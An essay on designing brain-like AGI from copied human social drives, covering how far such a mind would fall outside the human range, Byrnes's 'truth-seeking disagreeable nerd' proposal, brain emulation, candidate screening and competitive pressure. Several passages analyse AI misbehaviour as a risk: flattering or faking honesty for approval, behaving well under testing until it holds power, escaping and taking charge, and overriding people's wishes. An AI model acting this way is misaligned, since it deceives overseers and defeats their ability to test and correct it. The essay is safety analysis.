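Each of these displacements might be small, but they add up when a mind has many traits. This is easier to see in bodies than in minds, because bodies are easier to measure. Daniels (1952), in *The "Average Man"?*, looked for an average man among 4,063 of the flying personnel the US Air Force measured in 1950. He counted a man as average on a measurement if he was within about 0.3 standard deviations of the mean. On nearly every measurement, roughly a quarter to a third of the men qualified. He then eliminated everyone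 who wasn't average, one measurement at a time.

| Average in height, and then also in | Men left | Men expected if the measurements were unrelated |
|---|---|---|
| (height alone) | 1,055 | 1,055 |
| Chest circumference | 302 | 266 |
| Sleeve length | 143 | 82 |
| Crotch height | 73 | 22 |
| Torso circumference | 28 | 6 |
| Hip circumference | 12 | 1.6 |
| Neck circumference | 6 | 0.7 |
| Waist circumference | 3 | 0.2 |
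| Thigh circumference | 2 | 0.05 |
| Crotch length | 0 | 0.01 |

The last column comes from multiplying the shares of men who were average on each measurement separately. Although nobody was average on all ten measurements, more men remained after most rounds than this predicts, because tall men tend to have long arms and men with broad chests tend to have thick necks.

Pettys-Baker, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *A Contemporary Investigation into Anthropometric Dimensions and Applications for Design*, repeated the search with a slightly wider definition of average. Three of 6,068 US military personnel passed, and none of 2,391 civilians did. At the military rate, about 4 million of the world's 7.9 billion people would pass. (The paper gives 387 million, which is 100 times too high.)

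For the easy safety argument to work, an AGI would only have to be inside the human distribution in every respect, not that close to the middle. Suppose this means being within the central 95% of people on each of 20 traits. Most people would fail this test. About 36% (0.95^20) would pass if the traits were independent, and about 46% would pass if every pair of traits correlated at 0.3.

Those people are still human, and their friends can usually make sense of them. But the friends can assume that the rest of the person's mind works in the usual way, and nobody could assume that about an AGI.

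There are also too few people to cover every combination of traits. If each of 20 traits could only be low, medium or high, there would be 3^20, or about 3.5 billion, combinations. Even if people were spread evenly across them, each combination would have little more than two living people.

### Adding up small shifts

A hypothetical population of AGIs varies as much as people do, but its average on each of 20 independent traits is one standard deviation from the human average. We can measure how unusual one of these AGIs is by squaring its distance from the human average on each trait, in standard deviations, and adding up the 20 results.

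For people, each square averages 1, so the total averages 20, and 99% of people score below 37.6. For the AGIs, each square averages 2, with 1 from ordinary variation and 1 from the shift, so the total averages 40. About 55% of them would be farther from the human centre than 99% of people are.

Someone looking at one trait at a time might not notice anything odd, because about one person in six is at least one standard deviation above average on any given trait. The total squared distance may not reveal the shift either, because an AGI shifted by exactly one standard deviation on all 20 traits would score 20, which is also the average score among people. An examiner who knew the direction of each shift could detect it by adding up the unsquared distances. The AGI's sum would be 20, and the standard deviation of that sum among people is √20, or about 4.5. That puts the AGI about 4.5 standard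 deviations from average, as far out in that direction as one person in 260,000.

Real traits are correlated, so a fair measure has to treat common combinations of traits as less unusual than rare ones, as the Mahalanobis distance does. Suppose every pair of traits correlates at 0.3. If all 20 traits shift upwards, the shift adds 20/(1 + 19 × 0.3), or about 3, to the squared distance, and the AGIs' average squared distance is 23 instead of 40. If ten traits shift upwards and ten downwards, the shift adds 20/(1 − 0.3), or about 29, and the average is 49.

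Suppose kindness and honesty tend to go together in people. An AGI that is a little kinder but a little less honest than average would then resemble fewer people than one that is a little kinder and a little more honest. Incomplete copying might well produce the less common combination if engineers found the circuit behind kindness but missed the one behind honesty.

Nobody knows how many independent traits matter or how far an AGI would be from the average on each. If the traits were independent and the shifts were half a standard deviation, the average total would be 25, which is ordinary for a person.

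### What might keep an AGI close to people

Evolved systems often resist disturbance. The same human drives produce recognisably human personalities in palaces and slums, and some children keep their personalities after losing half of their cortex. A fairly good copy of the drives might therefore settle into a fairly human character. But evolution could make people robust only against problems their ancestors met, such as hunger or the death of a parent. That robustness might not extend to an AGI that thinks 1,000 times faster than everyone around it.

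Sympathy might also be easier to produce than Byrnes thinks. The AI researcher Beren Millidge argued in 2023 that sympathy didn't have to evolve as a special ability, because it arises when a brain learns to predict rewards. If seeing someone else's pain is enough like feeling your own, some of the bad feeling should carry over. An AGI might then develop sympathy even if engineers failed to copy the circuit for it.

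In *Against empathy-by-default*, Byrnes replies that the two situations aren't very similar, and that brains easily learn to feel differently about similar things, such as tofu and feta. His argument is the better one, because a brain that keeps learning should soon discover that another person's stubbed toe doesn't hurt, and the sympathetic feeling would fade unless something kept rewarding it. Capable adults with almost no sympathy are also easier to explain if sympathy needs its own circuit.

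A mind can also be far from the human average without being dangerous. People who give a kidney to a stranger are one example, and an AGI that never got bored or jealous might be a better colleague for it.

A mind can also have an ordinary total even though one trait is extreme. It might vary like a person's on 19 independent traits but have sympathy three standard deviations below average. Only about one person in 740 has so little. Its total squared deviation would average 19 + 9, or 28, and about one person in nine scores at least that high. A developer who checked only the total could easily approve it.

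### When each outcome is likely

The AGI would be most likely to treat people as a typical human does if engineers copied nearly all the social circuits, including those that recognise people, and raised it among live people at close to human speed. This seems the least likely outcome, because a company would have to train its AGI far below full speed while its rivals did not. The AGI might also change once it ran at full speed.

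An AGI is more likely to land in a tail of the human distribution if the copy is good but has one serious fault. If its sympathy reward were a fifth of the normal strength, it might resemble a callous person. If it failed to detect people who only typed, it might be warm to people on video calls but indifferent to those who emailed. These faults would be dangerous, but people have some experience of callousness and of caring more about those they can see.

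An AGI with copied human social drives would most likely have a mind that, taken as a whole, falls outside the human range. Even if every social circuit were copied perfectly, the AGI would have had no human childhood and would probably think faster than any person ever has. It could still be ordinary in some of the ways that matter most. It might experience a short conversation as weeks of waiting and have no fear of being hit, yet care about strangers roughly as much as most people do.

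## Choosing and testing a temperament

Engineers who knew how to copy human social drives could also modify them. People range from kidney donors to sadists, so a designer could pick a kind of person worth imitating and adjust the drives to produce that temperament.

### Less spite, more sympathy

Byrnes would leave out two of the four social rewards in his theory, the ones that make people enjoy an enemy's suffering and enjoy picking fights. *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* suggests a simple way to do this, which is to make the AGI treat everyone as a friend so that spite would never arise. The AGI could still stand up to a bully, because it would care about the victim and could work out that stopping the bully would help.

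Leaving out spite might handicap the AGI, though. Byrnes thinks people understand other people's feelings partly by briefly having those feelings themselves, so an AGI that had never felt spite might not notice it in a jealous colleague. He considers leaving in a trace of spite, or including it only during training.

Engineers could also give an AGI more sympathy, perhaps more than any human has, but that brings back the danger of the heroin drips. Suppose an old woman would rather be clear-headed and in pain than take a drug that makes her blissful. If sympathy were the AGI's only social drive, it would have a reason to drug her and no competing reason to respect her wishes.

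Suppose the AGI also dislikes overriding people's wishes, so that doing so lowers its reward by 50 units, and the drug would give her 100 units of pleasure. The AGI will drug her if it gets more than 0.5 units of reward from each unit of her pleasure. If it becomes able to invent a drug that gives her 10,000 units, that threshold falls to 0.005. So a level of sympathy that was safe in a weak AGI could be dangerous in a powerful one.

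Respect for other people's wishes may not be something that a large enough benefit can outweigh. Byrnes points out that normal people wouldn't force anyone into a life of artificial bliss. He argues that extremely strong sympathy would override every other motive and extremely weak sympathy would do nothing, so some range in between should do good without taking over. He doesn't know where that range is, and if benefits can even partly outweigh respect, the range will shrink as the AGI grows more powerful.

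An AGI could also follow society's rules while slowly changing them, until people asked for the drug themselves. Byrnes hopes that an AGI that took pride in respecting people would notice what it was doing and disapprove. He treats the slow change as a danger to design against, not as proof that the approach can't work.

### What approval adds and what it costs

On Byrnes's theory, that pride has to come from approval reward, the pleasure of being liked and admired. Parents can't stop their teenagers from admiring terrible people, but engineers could use facial recognition software to decide whose approval the AGI wants.

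Suppose they choose a man called Hugh. He beams when the AGI tells him that his business plan is excellent, and frowns when it tells him about a shortfall in the accounts. The AGI earns his approval by seeming honest and helpful. Byrnes thinks that seeming honest is easier to learn than honesty, because Hugh reacts at once to how the AGI comes across. The AGI could become an ordinary status-seeker that is happy to lie and cheat for praise.

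Byrnes prefers a different route to pride, which starts from something the AGI already enjoys. In his example, Bob loves the taste of wine. Bob finds it exciting when other people talk knowledgeably about wine, so he comes to admire them. Since he wants the people he admires to think well of him, he ends up proud of being a connoisseur, without anyone having to praise him for it first.

### An AGI that likes to argue

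For an AGI, Byrnes would replace the love of wine with a dislike of confusion and a delight in understanding. The AGI would enjoy clear explanations, admire people who gave them, and then want to be someone they would admire. It might become proud of being honest, clear and right. The pride in telling other people the truth is the useful part. The dislike of confusion wouldn't make the AGI safe by itself, since a schemer also needs to understand its situation.

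He calls the result a "truth-seeking disagreeable nerd AGI". It would tell its makers if it found a flaw in their favourite safety plan, and it would keep arguing even if they found that unpleasant.

Byrnes chose this temperament for a particular emergency. He imagines that a company already has a powerful and ruthless brain-like AGI, that its rivals are at most a year or two behind, and that its programmers have asked him what to build instead. His AGI could read every book and website but could not change anything. It would study how to protect the world from later, more dangerous AIs and discuss the options with people.

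A more obliging AGI would be worse at this job. If it wanted people to approve of it right away, it would flatter them, and if it wanted them to approve eventually, it might brainwash them. Byrnes thinks even an AGI that was proud of being helpful would flatter people, because most people don't find it helpful when someone refuses to drop an argument.

One commenter preferred an AGI so averse to risk that it would accept a small, certain payment rather than gamble on seizing power. Byrnes replied that the same caution could make it dishonest. If the AGI got $500 whenever people accepted its advice, flattering advice would be certain to earn the money, even if a rival AI later destroyed everyone. People might reject honest advice and pay nothing. The commenter disagreed, expecting honest work to pay almost as reliably.

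Byrnes realises that he is proposing an AGI rather like himself. He explains his own scrupulousness, and his urge to share whatever he thinks he has figured out, with the same theory of how curiosity becomes honesty. He attributes the idea's appeal less to narcissism than to "comfort born of familiarity". He also argues that if his view of the danger is correct, he has understood it better than almost anyone, so it makes sense to copy the trait that helped him.

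That argument depends on its "if" condition being true. Plenty of curious, stubborn people have looked at the same evidence and concluded that he is wrong, and he admits that people with his temperament disagree with each other all the time. He hopes an AGI could want the truth more than any human does and also be better at finding it. But a sincere AGI that reached a false conclusion would argue for it just as hard as for a true one, and its makers might find its arguments very persuasive.

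Byrnes has little confidence in the plan. "I hate it and expect it to fail", he writes, adding that all the others he can think of seem worse. People might not believe the AGI. It might also care so much about the future that it escapes and takes charge, or so little that it spends its time on something unimportant. Byrnes doubts that anyone who knew about algorithms but not about humans would have proposed such a roundabout mechanism. He finds this alarming, because a roundabout mechanism may break when conditions change, but also encouraging, because studying people turned up an idea that nobody would otherwise have had.

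The plan also depends on knowing which drives, at which strengths, produce this sort of adult, and nobody knows this yet. Byrnes's next project is to connect the large literature on human personality with his theory of innate drives, so that designers could aim for a sincere truth-seeker and avoid getting someone who says what people want to hear.

### Copying somebody we already know

Brain emulation would avoid that problem by scanning a particular person's brain and running the copy as software. An emulation isn't a brain-like AGI, because it starts with that person's memories instead of learning from the beginning. But it is the only case in which makers would copy an actual human mind, and they could choose whose. The economist Robin Hanson told Horgan, in *When Simulations Replace Reality*, that engineers would only need to know how each type of brain cell processes signals, not why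 the whole brain works. That would let them copy a woman's sympathy without knowing where in her brain it came from.

Mineault and colleagues summarise reasons from Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) for thinking that an emulation would be safer: we have long experience of people, an emulation could reason about our behaviour in turn, and it should inherit human motives.

The makers of a brain-like AGI could know far more about a human candidate than about any new AGI. A 50-year-old woman, for example, has left decades of evidence about her character. Her former colleagues, children and ex-husband can describe her, and she may have made real sacrifices for strangers.

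*Uploading Brain into Computer* (Feygin, Morris and Yampolskiy, 2018) proposes a selection process modelled partly on how NASA picked astronauts. Volunteers aged 21 to 65 from all over the world would first fill in an application. Those who remained would take tests of personality, values and intelligence, deliberately made a bit long and tedious to put off the half-hearted. Finally, a small group would live with the researchers, for as long as the project could afford, to show how they behaved when they weren't trying to impress anyone.

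The ideal candidate would be cheerful, charitable, compassionate and little interested in power. The organisers would reject anyone with a conviction for a violent crime, a serious brain injury, or certain diagnoses, including antisocial personality disorder and bipolar disorder. Bipolar disorder is a strange test of character, since it is little evidence of how kind someone is. The exclusions would also miss the many callous people who have neither a diagnosis nor a conviction.

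Feygin and her co-authors also want someone fairly passive and averse to conflict, which is nearly the opposite of Byrnes's disagreeable nerd. This may be a mistake, because a gentle person who can't say no is safe only if nobody asks them to do something terrible. The policemen at Józefów who didn't want to look weak in front of their comrades might have done less harm if they had minded conflict less.

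### What the candidate's record leaves out

A perfect emulation of a person would start out with that person's character. *Superintelligence 14*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's book, says that emulations are likely to have human desires "at least at the start".

Her friends have only known her living an ordinary life. An emulation of her running 1,000 times faster without a body would no longer live that way, and neither would a brain-like AGI. The emulation might also have much more power than she ever had, which could change how it behaved. Hanson expects emulations to keep most human desires even when they no longer serve any purpose, so her emulation might still get hungry or want children.

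The copying itself could change her. One commenter in the reading group worried that adding new abilities to an emulation could alter its character as dramatically as some brain injuries do. The commenter thought an engineered AI might even be a safer starting point, since its makers could trace how its values worked, which they couldn't do with a scanned brain. Byrnes also expects that getting emulations to run without dangerous long-term personality changes will be slow and difficult. According to MIT's McGovern Institute, scientists haven't agreed on what would make an emulation "good enough".

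Even a faithful emulation might be only a step toward something else. In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk based on joint work with Carl Shulman, Salamon called emulation "not a stable resting point" but suggested that it might help people build safe AI. A trusted emulation could do a thousand years of safety research in one year. Its owners could also edit it, or use its work to build something less human.

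Emulating a human brain is still far off. In 2026 researchers released a map of a male fruit fly's central nervous system, which has more than 166,000 neurons, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system*. A human brain has about 86 billion, roughly half a million times as many. People soon posted videos of the "fly" playing video games, but Mineault (2026) explained in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* that "we have not uploaded flies" and that most of the demonstrations he could check didn't run the full loop from sensation to movement. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* calls human-scale emulation within our lifetimes "a monumental task", with only a few hundred researchers working on it. Mineault and colleagues cite a workshop where participants rated emulation as potentially the most useful contribution neuroscience could make to AI safety,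 and the least feasible.

If brain-like AGI arrived before a scanner that could map a brain's connections, the AGI might have to invent one. Byrnes imagines it designing injectable robots small enough to enter a brain and record trillions of connections, but considers this unlikely to succeed.

### How much a test can tell you

Whether the makers edit an AGI's drives or copy a volunteer's brain, they will need to test the result before running a million copies. Suppose 4.5% of candidates are bad, the share used earlier for dangerous callousness, and a test rejects 90% of the bad ones and passes 90% of the good ones.

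Out of 1,000 candidates, 45 are bad and 955 are good. On average, 4.5 of the bad ones and about 860 of the good ones pass the test. So about 0.5% of those who pass are bad (4.5/864), which makes a candidate who passes nearly nine times less likely to be bad than one picked at random.

If bad candidates can fake their answers and the test catches only 20% of them, 36 get through. They make up 36/896, or 4%, of those who pass, so the test barely lowers the share of bad candidates, and it also rejects nearly a hundred good ones.

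| Bad share before the test | Bad candidates it catches | Bad share among those who pass |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5% | 90% | 0.5% |
| 4.5% | 20% | 4% |
| 50% | 90% | 10% |
| 50% | 20% | 47% |

The bottom half of the table may be more realistic. Feygin's team says the first person to have an emulation would gain a form of immortality but have no secrets left. Like dictatorship, that offer could attract an unusual number of people who want to live forever and rule, and a tedious questionnaire wouldn't deter them. For an engineered AGI, even half might be too optimistic, because Byrnes expects the default design to be ruthless.

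A test that passes 90% of good candidates and 10% of bad ones still divides the odds that a candidate who passes is bad by nine. If their results were independent, three such tests would divide the odds by 729, enough to reduce a 4.5% chance of a bad candidate to below one in 10,000. Starting from 50%, it would take five tests.

But the tests probably wouldn't be independent, because a candidate that fools one may fool the next in the same way. Suppose the 10% of bad candidates who pass the first test are skilled liars who can pass any test. Two more tests would remove another fifth of the good candidates but none of the liars, so the share of bad candidates among those left would rise from 0.52% to 0.64%.

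Engineers can also spoil a good test by reusing it. If an AGI fails, they'll probably adjust it and test it again. If the design stays bad through every adjustment but has a 10% chance of passing each time, it has a 65% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts. To avoid this, engineers would need to hold some tests back and use each one only once.

Questionnaires are the easiest tests to fake. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Personality test shows how AI chatbots mimic human traits* (2025) describes a personality test for chatbots that researchers applied to 18 models. They found they could reliably measure a chatbot's personality and precisely shape it. But one of them, Serapio-García, warns in Gates Cambridge's *‘Personality test’ shows how AI chatbots mimic human traits* that a chatbot can describe itself as very agreeable and then behave aggressively in real tasks.

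A mind that runs as software can be tested better than any employer can test a person. In a passage quoted in Overcoming Bias' *Shulman On Superorgs*, Shulman proposes putting copies of an emulation through exhaustive psychological testing and staged situations, while observing the software directly. Researchers could offer 1,000 copies the same bribe in 1,000 different ways, and no copy would remember the others' answers. If researchers could also read the copies' thoughts, the copies would find it much harder to lie.

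These methods should catch many more bad candidates than an interview would. But a mind clever enough to suspect that it's being tested could still behave well until it had real power, and control of the world is much harder to stage convincingly than a bribe.

### How competition could undo a good choice

A company might choose a temperament well, test it carefully and still lose to a company that didn't. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson works out what might happen to a world of cheap, easily copied emulations, or ems. He told Cerullo, in *An Interview of Robin Hanson On His New Book*, that intense competition would leave most ems descended from the few hundred people whose minds were best suited to being productive. These ems would be obsessed with their jobs and work most of the time.

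Nobody would have selected the copied workers for kindness. Cerullo asked how we could pass on our values if someone could always find and copy a more efficient worker. Hanson answered that our ancestors had little power over their descendants' values either. He thinks it would take strong global coordination to keep competition from shaping descendants' values, and he doesn't expect such coordination soon.

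The economist Bryan Caplan disagrees with Hanson about what owners would want. On Econlib (2016), he argued that most people would feel little sympathy for ems, and that humans would at first control which brains were copied and in what circumstances the copies woke up. He expected most ems to be effectively slaves, with little human personality left. His reason, given in another Econlib (2016) post, was that docile slaves are more profitable because owners don't have to spend anything on frightening them into obedience.

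A docile AGI does what its owner wants, so its conduct depends on whether its owner is decent, and it may not be safer than an ambitious one. Caplan's owners would avoid copying a worker like Byrnes's nerd, which keeps telling the company that its plan is dangerous.

Competition could also favour ruthless AGIs directly. Suppose 1% of AGIs are ruthless, and because they cheat a little and never turn down profitable work, their numbers grow 10% a month relative to other AGIs. They would make up about half of all AGIs after four years, or after about 38 years if the advantage were only 1% a month. A screening test that let through one bad design in a hundred would therefore only have delayed the spread of ruthless AGIs.

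This calculation assumes that cheating is profitable. Customers would rather deal with an honest AGI, so honesty might have the advantage if they could recognise it. Competition rewards whatever buyers and courts can see, so better tests and stricter liability could make decent AGIs more profitable.

Groups of copies might resist this pressure. Shulman's *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010) describes groups of related emulations that are willing to sacrifice themselves for the group. Members could even agree to be deleted before their values had time to drift. Shulman thought such groups could help solve global coordination problems but could also increase the risk of overriding human values.

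### Who gets to choose

Feygin and her co-authors compare the choice to deciding "what sort of god we would like". They want a global community to make it, but not through a popular election. They argue that elections may work for a country with some checks on power, but that the first emulation might face none. They would look for qualities like those of a good judge, including impartiality, empathy and wisdom. They don't explain how a global community would agree on anyone.

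They also think that the first emulation should be an expert in AI research, and preferably part of a whole team of AI safety researchers who go first. Yampolskiy is an AI safety researcher, so he and Byrnes both recommend somebody rather like themselves. They may be right, since people who have thought hard about a danger are useful when it arrives. But people in other professions would probably also see the case for choosing one of their own, which is a good reason not to let whoever proposes a temperament also decide whether it has passed the tests.

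Choosing several people would reduce the damage from one mistake, and Feygin's team hopes to include people from many cultures. Good screening makes choosing a group much safer. If ten people each independently pass the better test in the first row of the table, the chance that at least one is bad falls from 37% to about 5%.

By default, the first company to build a brain-like AGI will choose its temperament. Byrnes says that most people now working towards brain-like AGI either dismiss the risk of extinction or think it's easy to solve. Their choice might also last a very long time. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* explains that emulation or AGI would make it possible to preserve entire minds and keep asking for their judgments, with digital error correction preventing almost any change. Bad rulers have always died eventually, but such a mind might not, so its makers should at least leave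 someone else the power to replace it.
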